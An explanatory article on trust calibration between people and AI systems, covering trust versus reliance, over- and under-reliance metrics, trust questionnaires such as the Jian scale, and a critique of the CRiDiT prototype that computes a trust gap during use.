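# Trust calibration: measuring how AI changes users' trust and whether they rely on it too much or too little

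## Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust or rely on an automated system and how far the system's performance justifies it. The subject comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and grew out of accidents and missed benefits in partly automated work. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes several cases. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit.

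Researchers now study the same problem in AI systems that advise doctors, answer questions and write software. Users who accept everything such a system produces will act on its errors, and those who accept nothing will not benefit from it. To measure either failure, researchers must distinguish what users think of the system, what they do with it, and how good it is.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

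When a driver uses a navigation app to get to an appointment, her trust is an attitude, the expectation that the app will get her there on time. Her reliance is her behavior, taking the turns the app displays. The app's trustworthiness is how well it performs the task at hand, which here means how often its routes get drivers to their destinations on time.

Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent", whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver who could not possibly be late, for example, would have no need to trust a navigation system. Lee and See also drew on the work of the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Wisniewski and colleagues apply part of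 this sequence to a navigation system, where the attitude is that the system will probably get you there on time and the intention is your willingness to follow its route. A closed road or a passenger who knows a better way can still stop you from following it.

Some researchers use these words differently. Some count the willingness to be vulnerable as trust, which makes trust an intention, and others call reliance a "behavioral trust measure". Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object to treating reliance as a measure of trust, because trust is an attitude to the whole system that builds up over time, while reliance is something a person does with a particular recommendation. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, also describe a philosophical usage in which we merely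 rely on objects and trust only those who can betray us. On that view, the driver can trust her app only if she treats it as something like a person. Wischnewski and colleagues nonetheless use Lee and See's definition in their survey, as do most people who measure trust in machines.

### Why people rely on systems they distrust

Lee and See wrote that "trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." The driver may follow an app she thinks poorly of because she is in a strange city without a map, or trust it completely but leave it switched off on her daily commute. Lee and See pointed to operators who trust automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons for relying on a system that don't require trust, among them saving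 time, reducing workload and exploring what the system can do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice after deciding that it is still the best option available.

More software developers are using AI tools, but many distrust the output. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received over 49,000 responses to its 2025 survey. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that the number of developers using AI tools rose for the third year in a row. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used or planned to use such tools, up from 76% a year earlier, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and only 33% trusted it. Daily users made up 47.1% of respondents, and weekly users another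 17.7%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31.8% of them (47.1 + 17.7 − 33) used AI every week without saying that they trusted it.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each. The students compared pairs of electrical engineering explanations, one human and one AI-generated, some of them deliberately wrong. They saw the pairs first without labels, then with correct labels in one round and swapped labels in another. They trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One student thought AI was "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Pal and colleagues conclude that judgments of competence drive trust, that access and anonymity drive reliance, and that trust and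 reliance may operate independently.

Independence is probably too strong a claim. Eight people are too few to establish it, and they described their reliance in interviews, where nobody could observe it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance on an AI system, measured by a questionnaire on trust and intentions, and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared), so the two are related, but far too weakly for the questionnaire to replace measuring behaviour. Use of the underlying evidence was associated with lower stated reliance, and use of the AI's explanations with higher.

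Circumstances can also change reliance without changing trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of the task affected how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. This makes sense if trust is a broad impression of the system and reliance is a judgment about a particular case. A general readiness to trust machines is an even poorer guide to reliance. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the others detected 18.7%.

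### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The standard terms for these two failures, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is, and operators who hear mostly false alarms learn to ignore every alarm. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

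Studies of AI advice distinguish between over-reliance and under-reliance in single decisions. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's advice or action when it is wrong, such as when a programmer accepts suggested code that contains a security hole. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the advice when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, is one cause of over-reliance.

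Lee and See tied misuse and disuse to the accuracy of people's trust. Their diagram has the system's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent what they call distrust, which leads to disuse. Distrust in this sense means trusting a system less than its capability warrants. It includes a driver who expects an app to be right 80% of the time when it is right 95% of the time, even though in ordinary speech she trusts it a good deal.

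Besides matching on average, their account includes resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the app's arrival times are right on 95% of motorway trips and 55% of trips through roadworks, and the driver expects 80% and 70%. If she makes equal numbers of both trips, her average expectation matches the app's average performance at 75%. But the app's performance differs by 40 points between the two kinds of trip, while her trust differs by only 10, which is poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With low functional specificity, she has one opinion of the whole app. With low temporal specificity, her opinion doesn't change in the week after a bridge closes, when the routes are at their worst.

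Lee and See also said that trust should rest on the system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Studies that measure calibration nearly always treat trustworthiness as performance alone, because performance is the part researchers can count.

### Two quantities called a "trust delta"

"Trust delta" can mean either trust change or trust gap. Trust change is a person's trust after an interaction minus their trust before it. Trust gap is a person's trust minus the system's trustworthiness at one moment, on a common scale. Researchers can compute trust change from two questionnaires without knowing how good the system is. To compute the gap, they also need to measure the system's quality and ask about trust in a way that lets them compare the two. For example, they can't compare a 5 on a seven-point trust scale with an accuracy of 80%,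 but they can compare that accuracy with a person's answer to "How many of the next 100 answers do you expect to be right?"

The invented cases below use that question. A negative gap means too little trust and a positive gap too much.

| Case | Trust, before → after | Trustworthiness, before → after | Trust change | Trust gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wary user warms to a system that stays the same | 40 → 60 | 70 → 70 | +20 | −30 → −10 |
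| A well-calibrated user is charmed by the same system | 70 → 90 | 70 → 70 | +20 | 0 → +20 |
| The developer improves the system and the user only half notices | 60 → 70 | 60 → 85 | +10 | 0 → −15 |
| The user moves to harder tasks and only half notices the errors | 75 → 65 | 70 → 45 | −10 | +5 → +20 |

Trust rises by 20 for both the wary user and the charmed user, which brings the wary user closer to calibration and moves the charmed user further from it. After the improvement, trust rises and the gap falls below zero. On the harder tasks, trust falls but the gap widens above zero. The user has become more exposed to error, but a researcher who looked only at the change in trust would think the user had become more cautious.

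Many published studies report only how users' trust changed. When Wischnewski and colleagues searched for experiments on trust calibration, they excluded any that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation because, they argued, nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is warranted without information on the system's ability. They kept 96 of over 1,000 papers. All the studies in those 96 papers took place online or in a laboratory rather than in the field.

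### Why matching averages is not enough

A user can be calibrated on average without being able to tell an AI system's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user accepts 80 of the answers, chosen at random, and rejects the rest. The user's rate of reliance equals the system's accuracy, but on average the user accepts 80% of the 20 wrong answers, which is 16, and rejects 20% of the 80 right ones, which is also 16.

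If the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one, and the final score follows. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *h* for the share of its right answers that the user accepts and *f* for the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

final accuracy = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

Over-reliance is *f*, under-reliance is 1 − *h*, and *h* − *f* measures how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones. For the random follower, *h* and *f* are both 0.8, so the difference is zero. The final accuracy is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

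| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Follows the 80 right ones | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows all 20 wrong ones and 60 right ones | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

Three of these users rely on the system 80% of the time, yet their scores range from 60 to 100. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of ten decisions in which the AI is right on seven and a person follows it on seven. The outcome depends on how well the person can tell when the AI is right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore assess appropriate reliance case by case, by whether the person can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

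The table also shows that the random follower would score higher by accepting every answer. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if a system's errors are random and nobody can detect them, then for the best performance people should always follow the system when it is better than they are on average, and never when it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have a pattern that a person can recognise. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove better judgment. Suppose a new interface leads the random follower to accept 90 answers instead of 80. The final score rises from 68 to 74, but the user also accepts 18 wrong answers instead of 16 and is no better at spotting errors.

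In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the loss from poor reliance into two parts. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare the person's actual score with the scores of two ideal decision-makers who have the same information. The first is unconstrained, and the second must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the two ideal scores is the loss from relying too much or too little. The difference between the second ideal score and the person's actual score is "discrimination loss", the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases.

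For the random follower, the result of this analysis depends on what clues the questions contain. The example assumes that the user's own first answer was the opposite of the AI's on all 100 questions. If the questions contain enough clues to expose every error, the ideal decision-maker scores 100 and also follows the AI exactly 80 times. The user's level of reliance is then right, and the whole loss of 32 points comes from poor discrimination. If the questions contain no clues, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI every time and scores 80. Anyone who follows it only 80 times can score at most 68, so the whole loss of 12 points comes from relying too little. The user behaves identically in both situations, but needs help with spotting errors in the first and a better idea of how accurate the system is in the second.

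Guo and colleagues therefore use "over-reliance" only for reliance above the ideal level, whereas researchers more commonly count how many wrong answers people accept. They object that this count can suggest people rely on an AI too much when they actually rely on it too little. People who work with an AI often score better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, even though their mistakes are mainly wrong advice they accepted. An advantage of the common count is that researchers can compute it without first working out what an ideal decision-maker would have done.

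### The judge-advisor design

To see how advice affects a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They can measure this directly with the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on advice between people. The "judge" answers a question, sees the "advisor's" answer, and then gives a final answer.

Recording users' answers before they see the AI's can reveal differences that their final answers hide. For example, two hypothetical users both end up agreeing with the AI on 72 of the 80 questions it gets right. One had already answered 70 of those correctly, and accepted the AI's correction on only 2 of the other 10. The other had answered 20 correctly, and accepted the correction on 52 of the other 60.

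Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the AI confirms the first answer, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The other four are switching to a right answer, sticking with a wrong one, switching to a wrong answer and sticking with a right one. They built two rates from these four. Relative AI reliance measures how often people use good advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often they resist bad advice.

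The design has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind. One drawback is that people may anchor on their first answer and revise it less than they otherwise would. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI's recommendation appears. They prefer to study decisions where the person sees the task and the advice together, which resembles more workplaces but leaves no record of what the person first thought.

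### What people say, what they do and what logs record

Evidence about trust and reliance comes from three sources. Questionnaires and interviews record what users say. They are the only direct way to measure trust, which is an attitude, and how it changes, but they predict behaviour loosely, as the correlation of 0.425 suggests.

Experiments record what people do when the researcher knows which advice is right, which is necessary for counting over-reliance and under-reliance. But some common statistics don't take into account which advice was right. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure measures whether they were right to do so. The settings are also often artificial. In 20 of the studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who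 do small online tasks for pay, and in seven the researchers simulated the AI.

Product logs record what people do in their own work, where the results matter to them, and often cover very large numbers of users. They seldom contain the right answer, and they show what the user thought before seeing the AI's answer only if the user happened to type it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, notes that such records show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A user who checks an answer elsewhere before using it can leave the same log as one who never checks. If 20 of 100 suggestions are wrong, a user who accepts 80 may have rejected all 20 errors, or may have accepted suggestions at random and let through about 16 errors.

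## A simulated stock adviser: detecting changes in stated trust

Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared how well a single question, a questionnaire and a trust game detect changes in people's trust in an AI system. In their online experiment, 228 participants made stock-market investments with a simulated AI system.

Researchers can ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?", with answers from 1 to 7. Answering takes a few seconds, so they can repeat the question after every decision. In a questionnaire, people rate several statements about the system, and researchers combine the ratings into a score.

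In the standard trust game, which comes from experimental economics, a player receives some money and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the partner decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust because the player loses it if the partner returns nothing. Researchers can repeat the game to see how trust develops. In a Chinese study, *AI与人谁更可信* ("Which is more trustworthy, AI or people?"), 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six partners, some human and some AI.

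Wettstein and colleagues found that only the questionnaire was sensitive to changes in trust. They concluded that the trust game tracks changes in reliance. This makes sense, since handing over money is an act that can depend on more than trust. After a loss, for example, an investor may stake less because she has less to spend.

The single question probably failed because one answer is a coarse and noisy measure. Suppose chance shifts each answer by about one point (a standard deviation of 1). The difference between two single answers then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would easily hide a real half-point rise in one person's trust. Averaging answers to 12 statements reduces this standard deviation to about 0.4 if the errors are independent. Errors on similar statements tend to be correlated, so the actual improvement is smaller.

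The finding also assumes that people's trust changed during the experiment. The three instruments can't be checked against a true value of trust, and if trust stayed the same, the single question gave the correct result.

### How a trust questionnaire is built and scored

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common questionnaire by far is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, following a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They used cluster analysis to group similar words that people connect with trust in machines. The words fell into two clusters, trust and distrust, from which they drew the scale's 12 statements.

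People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". Researchers can score the answers in two ways:

- For a single score, they reverse the five distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, so that a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and then average all 12 ratings.
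- For separate scores, they average the seven trust ratings and the five distrust ratings without reversing anything.

The scale has known weaknesses. Expert reviewers for a database of scales at George Mason University point out that Jian and colleagues tested words but did not report how they turned them into the statements in the final scale. Researchers who study AI also often change the wording, for example from "the system" to "the AI", and rarely check whether the altered scale still works. Newer questionnaires have been tested more thoroughly. *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka and colleagues, 2025) describes one example. Kopka and colleagues showed candidate statements to ten experts and 30 lay people, kept ten statements, and tested those on 385 people in the UK.

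One basic test of validity is whether people give a better system a higher score. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 US participants two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. One system performed well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one stated, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good vehicle and 2.06 for the bad one.

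In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had 270 people read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Scores on the Jian scale differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations between the good and bad versions. Both experiments show that the scale registers large, obvious differences in quality. A stock adviser whose tips get slightly worse over an afternoon would be a much harder test.

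### Whether trust and distrust are opposites

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the low end of trust because the two had an almost perfect negative correlation in their data (−0.95 to −0.96). On that view, a single score can measure both without losing information. Others argue that distrust is more than a lack of trust and that a person can have high levels of both at once.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the two views with factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest number of underlying quantities that can explain how people's answers vary together. A model with one factor fitted badly, with an error of 0.157 on a measure where researchers usually want less than 0.06. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust reduced the error to 0.103, which is still above the usual limit.

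The same experiment gives another reason to separate trust and distrust. An earlier version of the paper, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), left out two of the 12 statements and reported a correlation of −0.67 between trust and distrust. Positive feelings while watching the videos had a correlation of 0.40 with trust but only −0.14 with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the second correlation should have been close to −0.40.

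McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they could not rule out that the scale's wording produced them. All the distrust statements are negative, and people may answer negative statements differently regardless of what they think of the system. The full scale was also highly consistent, so McGrath and colleagues kept the single score. Scharowski and colleagues recommend two scores, though they accept that their experiment cannot settle how many dimensions trust has. Each of their videos showed a system that did either well or badly throughout, which gave participants little reason to feel strong trust and strong distrust at once.

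In the 2024 paper's example, a user has learned that a chatbot writes good poems but gives bad scientific references, so she uses it for poetry and always checks its references. She has high trust and high distrust, while a newcomer who has never used a chatbot has little of either. If she rates every statement 6 and the newcomer rates every statement 2, their single scores are 4.33 and 3.67. Both scores are close to the middle of the scale, although only the first user knows the chatbot well.

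The Jian scale's items are about the system as a whole. As long as researchers use it that way, separate scores for trust and distrust preserve information that a single score loses. A defender of one dimension could argue that researchers should instead ask about the poems and the references separately, because the user has high trust in the poems and low trust in the references. Lee and See called such differences functional specificity.

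### Calculating a trust change

The figures below are invented. They show how one investor's trust in the adviser changes. She fills in the Jian scale before her first investment and again after her twentieth. By then, she has found that the adviser picks good shares but hides its fees.

| Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (average of 7 ratings) | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Distrust (average of 5 ratings) | 2.0 | 3.4 | +1.4 |
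| Single score (distrust reversed) | 4.83 | 4.83 | 0 |

The single score did not change, but the separate scores show that she both trusts and distrusts the adviser more. A developer would want to know about both changes. Kopka and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately for this kind of reason, but Scharowski and colleagues cite a finding that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

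For a group, researchers average each person's change in trust. They also need a control group, because trust can change for reasons unrelated to what they are studying. Users may get used to the system or read something about AI between the two questionnaires, or the market may go up. Suppose researchers want to know how a run of bad tips affects trust. They randomly assign six people to an adviser that starts giving bad tips halfway through and six to one whose quality stays the same. These changes in the trust score are also invented.

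| Adviser | Change for each person | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tips from halfway | −2.0, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Same quality throughout | 0, +0.2, +0.4, +0.6, +0.8, +1.0 | +0.5 |

The estimated effect of the bad tips is the difference between the two averages:

effect = (−0.5) − (+0.5) = −1.0.

Without the control group, the researchers would have estimated the effect at −0.5 instead of −1, because they would have missed that trust rises by half a point when nothing goes wrong. In practice, they would need many more than 12 people, because chance alone could produce a difference this large in such small groups.

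The average also hides the two people whose trust rose despite the bad tips. They may never have noticed that the tips were bad, in which case they are the users a developer should worry about most. In a more extreme case, half of a group gains 1.5 points, the other half loses 1.5, and the average change is zero. Whether those changes are good or bad depends on each person's trust gap, which can't be determined from the change alone.

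People with extreme first scores also tend to give less extreme ones the second time, because chance helped make the first score extreme. Very wary users can therefore seem to gain trust, and very confident users can seem to lose it, even when their attitudes haven't changed. The control group shows how much of this shift to expect.

### How asking can change the answer

Measuring trust more than once may affect the results. People who remember giving a 5 may give another 5 to be consistent, and rating whether the adviser is "deceptive" may lead them to start looking for deception. McGrath and colleagues note that the 12 statements interrupt people's work and may influence how they interact with the AI, so researchers usually give the scale only at the end of a task. This makes it hard to follow trust as it changes.

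McGrath and colleagues therefore made a short version with only three statements, on which people rate how confident they are in the AI, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. In two experiments with 182 and 180 people, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted people's intention to use them about as well as the full scale. But none of the three statements measures distrust, so the short version would have recorded the investor's growing confidence but not her growing suspicion.

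*Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking people about trust changes what they do. The 149 participants judged patterns in arrangements of simple shapes with an AI's help. Some answered a trust questionnaire before the first block of tasks and others before the second, and its length varied. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how quickly they finished. This is reassuring about behaviour, but asking about trust could still affect people's later answers.

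Using a control group that fills in the same questionnaires removes any effect of the questions that is equal in both groups, but not one that depends on the treatment. For example, a question about deception might make people quicker to notice bad tips. Researchers can check for this by having some participants answer only at the end.

Subtracting the first trust score from the second also removes any constant bias in the questionnaire. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, examined whether the Jian scale pushes answers upwards. If the scale added half a point to every score, the measured change would still be correct unless people reached the top of the scale, but a comparison between trust and the system's actual quality would be wrong by half a point.

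### Tracking trust over six months

Most experiments last less than an hour, but trust may take much longer to settle. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents in successive waves. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Respondents also rated AI's reliability and the safety of their data from 1 to 8.

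| Average rating (1 to 8) | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Data safety | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

People came to see AI as more reliable and less safe with their data. Averaging the two ratings would have hidden both changes, because the average fell only from 5.0 to 4.9. Hümmer and colleagues interpret this as people calibrating their trust in each aspect separately, but the ratings can't show that, because calibration also depends on how reliable and safe the tools were.

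The averages may have changed without anyone's opinion changing, because some people left the study between waves and others joined. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third. If students think AI is more reliable than staff do, that shift alone would raise the average. Hümmer and colleagues also recruited volunteers on one campus, had no control group and ran no statistical tests. If we treat the first and third waves as separate samples, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 1.6 points for the rise in perceived reliability. For data safety, the interval runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 0.2. The study is most useful for showing that different parts of trust can move in opposite directions, but it is a weak guide to how much they moved.

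Following the same people avoids the problem of a changing group of participants. In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) collected trust ratings over several weeks from 53 participants as they searched images with an AI's recommendations. Repeated ratings from each person let researchers calculate individual changes rather than only compare averages.

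### Does stated trust predict behaviour?

The main objection to questionnaires is that people don't act on their answers. Schrills and colleagues found "notably low" correlations between trust and how far people depended on the AI. Participants followed the AI at a rate that matched the reliability they had been told to expect. The researchers question whether trust is a general predictor of dependence. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) also found that reported trust and reliance are distinct, and recommend evaluating them separately.

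McGrath and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. In their first two experiments, models that included scores on the Jian scale explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the systems. The scores explained variation that age, education, a general tendency to trust machines and the quality of the system did not. But participants only read about these systems. They rated their trust and then, in the same survey, rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Anyone who tends to give high ratings would give them to both, and participants risked nothing by agreeing because they had no actual recommendation to follow. McGrath and colleagues note that intentions don't always lead to action and call for studies of actual behaviour.

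Scharowski and colleagues defend questionnaires on different grounds. If trust is an attitude, they argue, a study that measures only reliance hasn't measured trust. A low correlation with behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a questionnaire is bad, since people also rely on systems for reasons other than trust. This is a good defence of the questionnaire as a measure of trust, but not as a way of predicting behaviour. If investors' trust in an adviser falls by a point after a run of bad tips, the questionnaire has detected a real change in their opinion of it, but researchers would have to look at their trades to find out whether they have stopped buying the shares it recommends.

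## A chatbot that computes the trust gap during use

Researchers usually test whether trust is calibrated by comparing groups. Wischnewski and colleagues found that the most common test is whether people rate a reliable system as more trustworthy than an unreliable one. People can pass this test and still trust both systems too much. Measuring the trust gap would reveal this, and a system that calculated it during use could warn people before they acted on a bad answer.

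Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a prototype that attempts this. CRiDiT (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust) is a chatbot built on an OpenAI language model. At each step, it estimates the user's trust, *H*, and the machine's trustworthiness, *M*, both between 0 and 1, and calculates

trust gap = *H* − *M*.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks with made-up data, five each in hiring, corporate finance and law. Their sessions produced 144 logged steps. A researcher secretly watched each session and added instructions to some of the participants' prompts, telling the chatbot to include a flaw in its answer or to correct or explain something.

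### How the chatbot scores trust and trustworthiness

*H* starts as the average of a participant's answers to a questionnaire, rescaled from 1–7 to 0–1. After each response from the chatbot, the participant accepts or rejects it and rates its reliability and predictability, their own confidence and how critical the task is. Acceptances and rejections have a weight of 0.845 in the new score, and the ratings 0.155.

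*H* therefore mainly measures reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers typically measure reliance when they test whether trust is appropriate.

*M* starts at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam for such models. It then changes only when the hidden observer records an event. The observer chooses a quality that matters in the task, such as accuracy, marks the event as positive or negative, and gives it a severity from 0 to 1. CRiDiT converts this label into three shares that add up to 1: evidence that the system is trustworthy, evidence that it is untrustworthy, and uncertainty. It merges these shares with the earlier evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that may conflict. *M* is the trustworthy share plus half the uncertain share, so it starts at 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925.

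Under the published formulas, one negative event lowers *M* from 0.925 to about 0.80 if its severity is 0, and to about 0.73 if its severity is 1. Even the most trivial flaw lowers *M* by about 12 points, and the worst possible flaw by only about 19. Ding and colleagues chose the formulas' constants because they produced plausible behaviour in pilot sessions, and did not derive them from data.

CRiDiT then compares the gap with a threshold, which is 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring:

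- If the gap is above the threshold, the user is over-trusting.
- If the gap is below minus the threshold, the user is under-trusting.
- If the gap is anywhere in between, the user's trust is calibrated.

An over-trusting user sees a message saying to verify the output carefully. An under-trusting user sees one saying that the system performs well in general and "You can rely on it to improve efficiency." CRiDiT's policy also calls for asking the language model mainly to correct flaws when trust is too low and to explain the system's uncertainty and limits when trust is too high.

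### One legal session

Ding and colleagues trace the session of a participant with no legal background. These are the steps for which they describe a change:

| Step | Event | *H* | *M* | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questionnaire and benchmark set the scores | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Under-trust |
| 3 | Observer records a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 | Under-trust |
| 4 | Participant's trust score rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Over-trust |
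| 5 | Observer records a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Over-trust |
| 6 | Participant reacts to the flaw | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Over-trust |
| 8 | Observer has the chatbot correct itself | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 | Calibrated |
| 9 | Participant finds an inconsistency in the correction | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 | Under-trust |
| 10 | Participant reacts to an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 | Calibrated |

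The states in the table follow the published rule. Ding and colleagues report that the system did not intervene at step 3, although a gap of −0.072 is outside the legal threshold. Four of the 15 sessions logged the wrong threshold, which may explain the discrepancy.

At step 4, the participant moves into over-trust because *H* rises while *M* stays the same. *H* is the evidence for trust plus a share of the uncertainty, and the size of that share is called the base rate. CRiDiT leaves out a correction term from the original method when it merges the base rates for acceptances and ratings, which may explain at least part of the rise. Suppose a participant accepts one answer and gives middling ratings, and both base rates are 0.5. The merged base rate should also be 0.5, which would make *H* 0.63. Without the correction, the base rate is 0.84 and *H* is 0.86, close to the logged 0.876. *M*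 was 0.730, so an *H* of 0.63 would have meant under-trust. This participant's ratings may have been different, but the missing correction alone could have produced the over-trust.

The gap is largest at step 5 because of timing. The observer records a flaw before the participant sees the answer, so *M* falls one step before *H* can change. Ding and colleagues accept that this over-trust is "transient by construction".

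At step 9, the participant noticed something wrong with the corrected answer and trusted the chatbot less. The observer had already recorded the correction as positive evidence, which had raised *M*, so CRiDiT classified the participant as under-trusting.

### Three faults in the design

Across all 15 sessions, participants were over-trusting at 55 steps, under-trusting at 48 and calibrated at 41. Ding and colleagues found three faults that make these figures hard to interpret.

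One problem is that CRiDiT uses a general benchmark as the starting value for the chatbot's trustworthiness. Participants' first trust scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so all 15 sessions began in under-trust, before the chatbot had answered anything. To start as calibrated in the legal tasks, a participant would have needed an average of about 6.2 out of 7 on the questionnaire. The questionnaire also scored worries about privacy and risk in the wrong direction, so more worried participants began with higher trust scores. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines both trust and trustworthiness for a particular user, system and scenario. By that definition, an exam score is not evidence that someone is too cautious about a chatbot's legal work. Yet under CRiDiT's rule for under-trust, every new user would be told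 to rely on the chatbot more.

Setting a lower threshold for riskier tasks also did not work as intended. Ding and colleagues gave the legal tasks the lowest threshold because they considered them the riskiest, and expected the system to intervene there most readily. But the gap crossed the threshold at 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% of hiring steps and 82% of financial steps. The median gap (0.148) was about twice the size of the thresholds, so the gap crossed the threshold at 103 of the 144 steps.

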